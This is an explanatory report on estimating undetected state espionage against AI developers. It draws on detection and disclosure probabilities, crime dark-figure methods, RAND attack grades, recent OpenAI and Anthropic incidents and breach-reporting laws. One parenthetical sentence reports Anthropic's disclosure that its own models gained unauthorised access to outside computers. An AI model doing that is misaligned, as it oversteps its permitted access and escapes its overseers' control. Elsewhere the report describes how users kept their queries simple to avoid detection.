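# Estimating undetected espionage from dwell times, detection rates and expert judgment

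## What has to be estimated, and why known cases do not settle it

Estimating undetected espionage means inferring from indirect evidence how often spies have entered an organisation without the public, and perhaps the victim, learning of it. Criminologists face a similar problem with unreported thefts, as do epidemiologists with infections that no doctor saw, and both start from a count they know is too low. Espionage is harder to estimate than either because spies try to avoid detection and victims often have reasons to keep a discovery secret.

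People have recently begun making such estimates about the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that he was 90 per cent confident Chinese spies were already inside the two companies, as reported in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the remark irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. No public case settles the disagreement, and it is unclear how many would.

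In this report, an intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, whether or not the intruder takes anything. A penetration is unauthorised access gained for a foreign state, by hacking or through an insider.

### From attempt to disclosure

An operation can pass through five stages. Someone tries to get in (attempt) and gets in (success). The victim notices, or someone else notices and tells the victim (detection). Investigators work out who was behind it (attribution), and the case becomes public (disclosure). The last two can come in either order, and an operation can stop at any point.

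Some well-publicised reports describe only attempts. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports the security firm's finding that a China-aligned group posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to try to steal the logins of AI policy experts. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, the targets worked at think tanks, law firms and universities, and Proofpoint had confirmed no successful break-in but warned that the full scale might be larger. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure to the US securities regulator that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and that it expects more of them. This disclosure also concerns attempts, whereas the quantity to be estimated here is the number of such applicants who were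 hired and never found out.

OpenAI's own surveillance-countermeasures team found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026 (Forlini 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The FBI arrested an engineer, the Saudi citizen Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October and announced the arrest on 13 October, less than two weeks after the device was found. The extent of the alleged recording took longer to emerge. In October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak. By late November, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from throughout September, and that he had uploaded at least some recordings to a cloud service (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*).

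It is still unclear whether a state was behind the device. The charge in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) is interception of oral communications, not espionage. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports that investigators have been examining whether the defendant gathered material to offer to the Saudi government without having been recruited. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. It concerns the eavesdropping charge and need not decide whether a state was involved. So the case does not yet count as a penetration, even with a device, a suspect and security-camera footage.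 It also became public through an arrest, and if the sweep had found a device but no suspect, there would have been no charge to announce.

### The basic equation

The stages give a simple relation between what the public sees and what happened:

public cases = true cases × detection probability × disclosure probability

The detection probability is the chance that the victim ever learns of a given intrusion, either by discovering it or by being told by someone who did. The disclosure probability is the chance that a detected intrusion becomes publicly known. OpenAI, for instance, did not publicly disclose a 2023 breach, which became known when the press reported it the following year.

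Suppose the public record holds three cases. If the probability that a victim detects an intrusion and the probability that a detected intrusion is disclosed are both 0.5, a quarter of all intrusions become public, and the true number is about 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12. If both are 0.1, one in a hundred becomes public, and the true number is about 300. The three cases give no reason to prefer either estimate. Outsiders also cannot tell from the public count whether an industry is failing to detect its breaches or hiding them. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a disclosure probability of 0.1, there are about 60 true cases, and the victims know of about 30. If the two values are swapped, there are still about 60 true cases, but the victims know of only about 6.

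Waiting for more public cases does not reveal the true number of intrusions. Twelve intrusions a year with a quarter becoming public, and 300 a year with one in a hundred becoming public, both produce an average of three public cases a year. If intrusions begin independently of one another and at a steady rate, the year-to-year scatter is also the same. Thirty years of newspaper reports would therefore give a close estimate of the average without showing whether the true number was 12 or 300. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. With public cases alone, the product of the three terms on the right is identifiable, but the true number is not. Estimating the true number requires another kind of data, such as results from a test that measures the detection probability directly.

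The equation also oversimplifies by assuming that every intrusion has the same chance of becoming public. Suppose there are 100 clumsy operations, of which 10% become public, and 100 skilled ones, of which 1% do. The public record would then show ten clumsy operations and one skilled one, and a reader would wrongly conclude that skilled operations are rare. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, encountered this problem when it studied how to protect AI models from theft. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and how frequent advanced methods are. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, because it comes from people with access to secret records, but it is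 consistent with the arithmetic above.

"True cases" can mean either incidence, the number of intrusions that begin in a period, or prevalence, the number under way at a given moment. When the rate is steady, prevalence equals incidence multiplied by the average duration. If six intrusions begin each year, on average one is under way at any time if each lasts two months, and twelve if each lasts two years. A claim that spies are inside a company today is about prevalence, so testing it against a yearly count of break-ins also requires some idea of how long intruders stay.

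### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Most evidence about hidden intrusions is neither proof nor noise, so an estimator needs a way of giving it a weight. Bayes' rule does this most simply in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a neighbour is away one evening in five, the odds that she is away tonight are 1 to 4. Her windows are dark on 80 per cent of the evenings when she is away and 20 per cent of those when she is at home, so the likelihood ratio for dark windows is 4. If her windows are dark tonight, the odds become 4 to 4, an even chance. Dark windows are fairly strong evidence that she is away, but they don't settle the question because she is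 usually at home.

The same calculation applies when no case has become public. Suppose a developer has suffered either one penetration or none. If there was none, there will be no public case, leaving false reports aside. If there was one, the probability of no public case is 1 minus the product of the detection and disclosure probabilities. If both are 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and an initial 50 per cent estimate that a penetration occurred should fall to 43 per cent. If both are 0.1, the ratio is 0.99, and the estimate should fall only to 49.7 per cent. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence of no penetration unless detection and disclosure are both likely. It is even weaker evidence for the most recent months, because discovery takes time.

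### What a state would want from an AI developer

An AI developer holds two assets that would interest a foreign state: model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned parameters of a trained model. Whoever holds the file can run the model, given enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND notes the structure of the weights may reveal. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, gives a rough measure of their value. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance. Stolen weights are useful at once but lose value as newer models appear. A stolen insight can improve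 successive generations of models, but only if the recipient has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Weights and insights leak differently. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND says their size helps the defender because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. Sending one terabyte over a line carrying 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. An insight may leak through conversation alone. In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares AI developers with trading firms whose staff told him that an hour's conversation could give away the firm's whole advantage. Participants in a workshop held for the later RAND study likewise thought that some of the most transformative ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

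The detection probability depends on what is taken. Stealing weights normally involves a very large transfer out of a guarded store, which someone could notice, although a patient intruder can spread it out. An idea may be lost without any such event. A rival's later use of the same technique is weak evidence of theft, since the rival may have discovered it independently. A single detection probability for "espionage against AI developers" would average over these two quite different cases.

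### RAND's five operational capacities

The attacker's capability also matters. RAND sorts operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale.

| Grade | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
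| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people of varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

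The grades describe operations, not countries. The same state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets, so an estimate depends on how high a priority AI developers are for that state, which outsiders have to guess. The inclusion of insiders in OC3 can also mislead, because that grade covers an employee acting alone, with good access but little money. An employee recruited or planted by an intelligence service can draw on the service's resources.

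The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's skill. RAND's expert ratings of attack methods refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 92 per cent.

### Four claims about AI developers

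"China has penetrated the labs" can mean at least four things:

- Any access: a state has at some time entered a leading AI developer.
- Current access: a state is inside one now.
- Collection of insights: a state is gathering algorithmic insights systematically.
- Theft of current weights: a state has copied the weights of a current frontier model.

Any access is by far the easiest to believe, because every developer, every state and every past year adds a chance that it is true. If each of five developers had an independent 37 per cent chance of having been entered, the chance that at least one had been would be 90 per cent. Current access is a claim about prevalence, and it stops being true when the intruder leaves or the company dismisses the spy. Collection requires a continuing supply of useful material. A foothold on an office laptop may yield none, while a state could learn a good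 deal from talk outside the building without entering any system. Theft of current weights requires reaching the best-guarded file and getting it out, and a state would have to do this again for each new model.

A person can therefore believe one claim strongly and another weakly. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that an intruder has gained some access, think that in half of those cases the intruder is still there, and give an intruder who is still there a 10 per cent chance of having copied the current weights. Multiplying these gives a 4.5 per cent chance of theft by that route. The figures are invented, but anyone who infers "they have the model" from "they have got in" is assuming values for the same probabilities without stating them.

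People often make that move. Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumes that all American AI labs are "fully penetrated" and that China receives "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". Andreessen's stated reason is that entry would be trivially easy, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops. That reason concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it supports the claim that China has some access much better than the claim that it receives nightly downloads. Coxon's 90 per cent figure likewise concerned the presence of spies. On theft, he said that China could take the companies' advances whenever it chose, which is a claim about ability. NDTV's article also connects infiltration with distillation, which is training a smaller model on the answers that a larger one gives through its public interface. Distillation is not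 penetration, because it requires no entry into the developer's systems.

If a court or an investigation established that the engineer in the OpenAI case had acted for a state, that would prove the claim of any access, but not the claim of current access, because the company has dismissed him. Dozens of recorded meetings would be some evidence of collection, though prosecutors describe discussions of partnerships as well as capabilities, and a recording of a commercial negotiation contains no algorithmic insight. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated any weights.

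## The dark figure: how criminologists estimate unrecorded crime

The dark figure is the number of offences that occurred but appear in no record. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) traces the idea to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who introduced it in 1832. Quetelet knew that court records covered only some crimes, but he argued that the records were still useful, provided that the ratio of known to unknown crime stayed nearly constant. On that assumption, a 10 per cent rise in recorded theft means a rise of about 10 per cent in all theft, even if nobody knows the total.

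There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Victims report serious offences more readily than minor ones, and new laws, publicity campaigns and police routines all change how many reports end up in the statistics. If 20 per cent of victims go to the police one year and 40 per cent the next, recorded crime doubles even if the amount of crime stays the same. Recorded offences may also differ in kind from unrecorded ones. In 1967 the American sociologists Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss argued that, with any new way of uncovering hidden crime, it matters more which crimes it finds than how many.

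People still make this assumption because it is convenient. In *Quantify your guestimates*, an article on hidden numbers in intelligence work, Joergensen and Hartvigsen (2020) describe how people keep quoting the Danish Crime Prevention Council's estimates of unreported crime for years, as if a ratio from 2009 still held in 2016.

### Surveys and multipliers

Criminologists have two main ways to estimate crime missing from police records. In a victim survey, they ask a sample of the public what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In an offender self-report, they ask people in confidence what offences they have committed, which helps with offences such as drug use that have no victim to report them. Both methods depend on who answers and what they remember. Only about 32 per cent of the people approached for the Dutch victim survey respond.

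Surveys also supply the reporting rate for a cheaper technique, the multiplier method:

estimated offences = recorded offences ÷ reporting rate

If the police in a town recorded 200 burglaries, and a survey in similar towns found that 40 per cent of victims report a burglary, the estimated total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500, which is the recorded number times a multiplier of 2.5. The calculation is sound only if the reporting rate applies to the crimes being estimated. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025), a Dutch study, includes figures showing that reporting rates for online crime vary widely. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key.

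| Offence and victims | Share reported to the police | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Deadbolt ransomware, mainly individuals and small businesses | 2.8–5.1% | 20–36 |
| Online fraud in the UK, US, Portugal and the Netherlands | 11.5–14% | 7–9 |
| Ransomware, Dutch companies with two or more employees | 18% | 5.6 |
| Ransomware, large Dutch companies | 48% | 2.1 |

Someone who had ten police reports and no idea which row applied could put the true number anywhere from about 20 to 360.

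The ransomware rates for Dutch companies come from the Cybersecurity Monitor, a survey by the national statistics office that covers around 20,000 companies and 22,000 self-employed people. From its answers the office estimated 2,300 ransomware attacks on businesses in 2021 and about the same number in 2022, leaving out the self-employed. The Dutch police files held 434 completed attacks on companies for the whole of 2019 to 2022. Under-reporting accounts for only part of this difference. If companies reported 18 per cent of the roughly 4,600 attacks in 2021 and 2022, the police should have received about 830 reports in those two years, nearly twice as many as they had in four. (The study's breakdown by company size gives higher reporting rates, which would widen the gap.)

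The two sources probably measure different things. The study suggests that the survey may include attempted attacks and companies affected only through an attack on a supplier. Police may also fail to record some reports as ransomware. Whatever the explanation, dividing 434 by 0.18 gives about 2,400 attacks over four years, barely half the number the survey implies for two years.

Business surveys have weaknesses of their own. Only about half of the companies approached for the equivalent survey in England and Wales take part, and the others may have had different experiences. One employee usually answers for the whole company and may not know of incidents in other departments. In British research, 30.8 per cent of victimised companies answered "don't know" or gave no answer. Bellert and colleagues add that companies have reasons to conceal incidents even in a confidential survey, so the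 difference between survey and police figures is not the whole dark figure.

Ransomware is also one of the easiest computer crimes to survey, because the attacker tells the victim about it to get paid. Espionage is harder to survey because a spy who copies a file tries to keep the victim from finding out.

### Carrying a multiplier over to espionage

Applied to espionage, the multiplier argument would run as follows:

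1. The public record gives a count of penetrations at organisations of a certain kind.
2. In a confidential survey, such organisations will disclose the cases they kept quiet.
3. The organisations know about all the penetrations they have suffered.
4. The share of cases that becomes public is the same for the surveyed organisations as for those in the public count.
5. Dividing the public count by that share therefore gives the true number of penetrations.

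The public count is small and its entries are disputable. If there are three cases and one is like the OpenAI recording device, where a state's involvement is unproven, leaving it out lowers the estimate by a third. Getting candid answers is also a problem, although survey researchers can ask about secrets without exposing any one respondent. It is harder to be confident that a handful of AI developers, among the world's most attractive targets, make the same share of their cases public as a broad sample of companies.

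The argument fails because it assumes that victims know they have been penetrated. A company that has never noticed an intruder will truthfully answer "none", even in a confidential survey. The survey therefore measures the probability of disclosure but not the probability of detection. Suppose there are three public cases, and surveyed companies report that they publicised one in five of the penetrations they knew of. Dividing 3 by 0.2 gives 15 detected penetrations. The true total is 30 if victims detect half of all penetrations, and 300 if they detect one in twenty.

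The result is still useful as a minimum. If a well-run confidential survey found even one confirmed penetration at a leading AI developer, that would establish the claim of any access. But the survey could not set an upper limit on any of the four claims. The same is true of the anonymous surveys that Joergensen and Hartvigsen suggest counter-intelligence officers use to count unreported security breaches among their own forces, because soldiers can only report breaches they noticed.

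### A published estimate of Chinese commercial espionage

*The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China's Commercial Espionage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, tries to estimate undetected espionage from the offender's own records. It starts from the common estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year, which it says covers only losses that companies detect and report. It then counts operations in the Mitrokhin Archive (notes a KGB archivist copied from Soviet files) and the Venona papers (Soviet messages that American codebreakers deciphered), and finds about 25 unknown to the victim for every one the victim knew of. Multiplying $225 billion by 25 gives $5.6 trillion a year.

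Soviet records are a better source than a survey of victims because they include operations that the victims never noticed. They are espionage's closest equivalent to an offender self-report. A ratio of 25 to 1 would mean a detection probability of about 4 per cent. However, the author calls the count cursory and does not list the cases, so readers cannot check the ratio or tell how long a victim had to discover an operation before it counted as unknown. The surviving records also cover only a selection of Soviet operations.

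The calculation also depends on the ratio holding for another state, another century and a different kind of target. Quetelet assumed a constant ratio too, but there was much more reason to expect one for thefts in one country from one year to the next. The author also acknowledges assuming that a ratio between numbers of cases holds for sums of money. The 25 to 1 ratio would give $1.1 trillion if undetected thefts were worth a fifth as much as detected ones on average, and more than $5.6 trillion if the best-hidden operations took the most valuable secrets.

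The result also depends on what the $225 billion includes. If that figure already allowed for undetected theft, the calculation counts the hidden part twice. The article also multiplies only the bottom of its range. The top, $600 billion, would give $15 trillion, more than half of American GDP. The author responds to doubts about the size of the total by comparing it with the value of all American companies, estimated in the article at $110 trillion or more, and says that an imperfect estimate is better than none. But an estimate that can change by several trillion dollars depending on an untested assumption gives little guidance on how much theft there is. The article makes a reasonable case that detected losses understate the total, but its support for any particular multiplier is weak.

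### Estimating offending and detection together

Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, took a different approach, using records of inspections. His model has one equation for the probability that someone offends and another for the probability that an inspector detects the offence, and the analyst estimates both at once from their product:

probability of a recorded offence = probability of an offence × probability of detecting it

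Analysts cannot work out the chance of an offence and the chance of detection from their product alone, just as they cannot from the count of public espionage cases. To separate the two, they need an outside variable that changes one without changing the other, which economists call an instrument.

Suppose an agency assigns two inspectors at random to similar factories. One finds violations at 20 per cent of her factories and the other at 10 per cent of his. Random assignment rules out any systematic difference between the factories, so with enough visits the agency can safely conclude that she is twice as good at finding violations. The share of factories that break the rules is still uncertain. It is 20 per cent if she misses nothing and 40 per cent if she misses half.

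The tax study *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) used real inspectors in this way. It drew on special audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 1982 and 1985. For each year, it estimated a separate detection rate for each of the 43 examiners who had audited at least 15 of the returns. The average examiner found about half of the evasion. The model's estimate of total evasion in 1985 was $1.96 for every dollar that examiners found, with a range of roughly $1.60 to $2.40.

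IRS estimates provide an independent check on Feinstein's method. The IRS had derived most of its own multipliers by having examiners with extra information go over some returns again. For people who filed returns in 1987, it estimated the lost tax at $67 billion, and Feinstein's method gave about $66 billion. Such close agreement between two quite different methods is good evidence that the general level was right. However, Feinstein's model unexpectedly implied that examiners detected a smaller share of overstated deductions than of unreported income, even though deductions leave a paper trail.

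Feinstein warned that the absolute level of detection is the least reliable part of such an estimate. In one version of the model, the data determine only the product of the offending and detection rates, however many returns there are. In the other versions, the level depends on the detection rates the equations imply for the best examiners, which ranged from about 75 per cent to over 90 per cent. He suggested giving some outstanding examiners a set of reference cases, which would help to establish the level for everyone else.

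In a preliminary paper, Bellert and colleagues try to estimate unreported cybercrime without inspection records. They compare the incidents that companies reported to the police in two Swiss cantons, St Gallen and Zug, with a register of all companies there. They assume that some factors, such as being a retailer or a period when most people worked from home, affect whether a company is attacked but not whether it reports the attack. They also assume that being listed on the stock exchange or subject to a new disclosure law affects only reporting. Companies reported incidents at a rate of 0.03 per cent a month in St Gallen and 0.01 per cent in Zug. The estimated true rates were between 2.4 and 17.9 per cent a month, which would mean that more than 99 per cent of incidents went unreported.

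These results are fragile. Adding company size to the variables that affect attacks cut the estimate for Zug from 9.8 to 2.4 per cent. The paper also tested whether the outside variables affect only what they are supposed to. The tests gave values between 31 and 145, and any value above 6.63 is a warning that they may not. A listed company may well attract more attacks as well as report more of them, and if so the model cannot separate the two effects.

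### What hidden cartels add

Cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree on prices or divide up markets, resemble espionage more closely than tax evasion does. The participants hide the agreement, and the victims, their customers, usually do not know about it. Feinstein's method is hard to apply to cartels because it requires a list of everyone investigated, including those found innocent, and competition authorities seldom provide one.

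Economists have therefore tried other methods for the same problem. Two studies cited by Bellert and colleagues used the lifetimes of discovered cartels to estimate the chance of being caught in a given year, which came to 13 to 17 per cent in the United States and about 13 per cent in the European Union. Those figures describe only cartels that were eventually caught. Ormosi (2011), in *How big is a tip of the iceberg?*, instead borrowed a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations by catching animals repeatedly.

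*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies cartels in Finland, where they had much less reason to hide because they were legal for most of the second half of the twentieth century and could enter themselves in a government register. The study covers 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990, of which 134 had a known nationwide cartel at some point. Because an industry with no recorded cartel could still have had one, the study treats each industry as being in one of two hidden states, cartel or no cartel, and uses the years in which the state could be observed to estimate how often industries moved between them. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a new cartel had a 20 to 30 per cent chance of forming in any year and an existing one had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of continuing. By the end of the 1980s cartels covered more than 90 per cent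 of Finnish manufacturing.

That percentage does not apply to countries where cartels are illegal, still less to spying. Estimating undetected espionage also requires some period or place in which the hidden activity can be observed, which means an opened archive or a defector's files. No such records are public for Chinese operations against AI developers.

### Is there an outside variable for espionage?

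Most of the obvious candidates fail. Companies buy better monitoring when they expect to be attacked, so the best-defended networks may also be the most heavily targeted. An international crisis may increase attempts, but it also makes defenders more alert. A new disclosure law changes how many detected cases become public, which helps estimate the probability of disclosure but not the probability of detection.

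The best candidate is the assignment of investigators. A government could send threat hunters, specialists who search a network for intruders without waiting for an alarm, to several hundred technology companies. It could assign teams of differing skill at random and record every search, including those that found nothing. Planting some simulated intrusions would supply the reference cases that Feinstein wanted. No government or company appears to have published results from such a programme.

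Even then, there would be too few AI developers to base an estimate on them alone. The Swiss estimates use more than 3.6 million monthly observations of companies in each canton and are still unstable. Observing five leading developers every month for five years would provide only 300 observations. The estimate would have to come from a much wider group of companies, and someone would have to judge how much AI developers differ from that group.

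This kind of programme would be most informative about current access, since a search finds intruders who are present at the time. It could also inform estimates of any access, past or present, where logs and other traces of earlier intrusions survive. For the systematic collection of insights, it would cover only what spies take from computer systems and would miss what they learn from conversation. It would be least useful for the theft of current weights, because only a few organisations hold such files and the most capable attackers might be the ones who steal them. If operations at OC5, RAND's highest grade, can evade every team, all the teams will report finding nothing, however many such operations there have been.

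## Intrusions that were detected but never made public

A survey of victims can at best uncover intrusions that somebody already knows about. These are a separate part of the dark figure because a disclosure law or a leak by an employee can expose them, unlike intrusions nobody has noticed. The number of known intrusions that stay secret depends on the probability of disclosure. For AI developers, the evidence on that probability consists of a few cases, the reporting rules and some figures from other kinds of crime.

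### How two intrusions came out

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) relies on two anonymous sources and reprints the New York Times report that revealed details of the breach. The sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. In their view the hacker was acting alone and had no link to any foreign state that they knew of, so they saw no threat to national security.

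The report appeared in July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not previously disclosed the breach. Between the meeting and the report, Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. After OpenAI dismissed him, he alluded to the breach on a podcast. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

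If OpenAI's account is right, this was an intrusion but not a penetration. No outside investigator is known to have checked that account, and the company did not call in the FBI, which might have tested it. The hacker took the kind of material that a state collecting algorithmic insights would want. The incident stayed secret for more than a year even though the whole company's staff had been told, so one known only to a small security team could presumably stay secret longer.

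The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became public within two weeks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks, as The Next Web (2026) explains. It gave a limited group of companies access so that they could find weaknesses in their own software. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this on 21 April, citing an unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen.

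*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members reportedly asked the model only for simple things, such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes this as a way to keep Anthropic from noticing them. They still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared.

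Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating and said it had detected no breach outside its supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company said it was "investigating a report", which suggests but does not prove that it learned of the access from the press. If so, Anthropic did not know about the access before the public did, and the case is no evidence about how often developers disclose what they find. If Bloomberg's source had kept quiet, Anthropic might never have discovered the intrusion.

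David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could reach the model, China had already done so. The ease of entry makes it more likely that a competent intelligence service would have succeeded if it had tried, but it is much weaker evidence that one did try. Being able to use the model, as the group was, is also different from having its weights, and no report suggests that the group copied them.

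The recording device at OpenAI became public through an arrest, so a breach-reporting rule brought none of these three cases to light. (Anthropic did volunteer, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls, that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers, but there it was the source of the intrusions and not the victim.)

### What the reporting rules would reveal

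Suppose a spy copies research notes or model weights from a privately held American AI developer. The company finds out, but nobody is hurt, no service stops working and the spy takes no personal data. The main American and European rules would apply as follows.

| Rule | Must the company report stolen research notes? | Must it report stolen weights? | Who receives a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | No, because it is not listed | No, for the same reason | Investors and the public |
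| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Perhaps | Probably, under the draft rule | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| GDPR | No | No | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 | Only if it runs a covered service | Only if it runs a covered service | National authority |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear | Yes, if it signed the code | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | California Office of Emergency Services |
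| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | New York Department of Financial Services |

A listed American company files Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when something important happens between its regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers material cyber incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The company has four business days to file, starting from its decision that the incident is material, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* also indicates, not from its discovery of the incident. The US Attorney General can have a filing delayed if it would endanger national security or public safety, which a government might well argue after a theft of frontier weights.

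Item 1.05 is the only rule in the table that leads directly to publication. It covers Google DeepMind through its listed parent, Alphabet, and would cover other developers once they listed their shares. But a company of Alphabet's size could reasonably conclude that losing some research notes was not material to its investors.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would also apply to private companies. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA estimates that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). They would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably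 believing it had occurred.

Information technology is one of the sectors CIRCIA covers, and a substantial loss of confidentiality alone can make an incident reportable, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A large AI developer would therefore probably have to report stolen model weights, although the final rule could change the criteria. The report would go to CISA. The act exempts such reports from freedom-of-information requests, so CIRCIA would give the government more information about this layer but add little to what the public knows.

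California and New York have laws specifically for AI developers, but they define reportable theft very narrowly. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Other kinds of incident also count, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but a spy who copies the weights and uses them quietly would trigger none of them. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. The public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law and will see only anonymised, aggregated information in annual summaries that begin in 2027.

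New York's legislature first passed a broader rule than California's. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). A government's theft of frontier weights could plausibly have met that test before anyone was hurt. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires death or bodily injury, as California's law does. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Its reports are also confidential, and its annual summaries start in 2028.

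Europe's rules are wider in some places. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply if the stolen notes came with personal data, such as customer records. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in listed sectors. AI development is not a listed sector, but a developer might qualify by providing a cloud service. For cloud providers, the EU's detailed rules treat the exfiltration of trade secrets, which could include both notes and weights, as a significant incident. The provider must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The authority can inform the public if it thinks this necessary.

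The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The act defines these by their consequences, such as death or serious damage to property, which a silent theft may not cause. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. It is unclear whether the copying of research notes would count as a serious breach. The AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives.

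In the United States, a privately held developer that discovered such a theft could therefore currently keep it from the public and the authorities lawfully, unless it had other obligations. Cleared defence contractors, for example, must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. OpenAI's 2023 decision would have been just as lawful under the rules in force in late 2026.

### Why companies keep quiet

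Victims sometimes have good reasons to stay silent. While investigators are working out how an intruder got in and which accounts he controls, publicity would warn him to destroy evidence or move to a part of the network they have not searched. If an intelligence agency tipped off the company, an announcement could also expose the agency's source. Governments may ask a victim to delay disclosure for either reason, and the delay clause in the SEC rule shows that regulators expected such requests.

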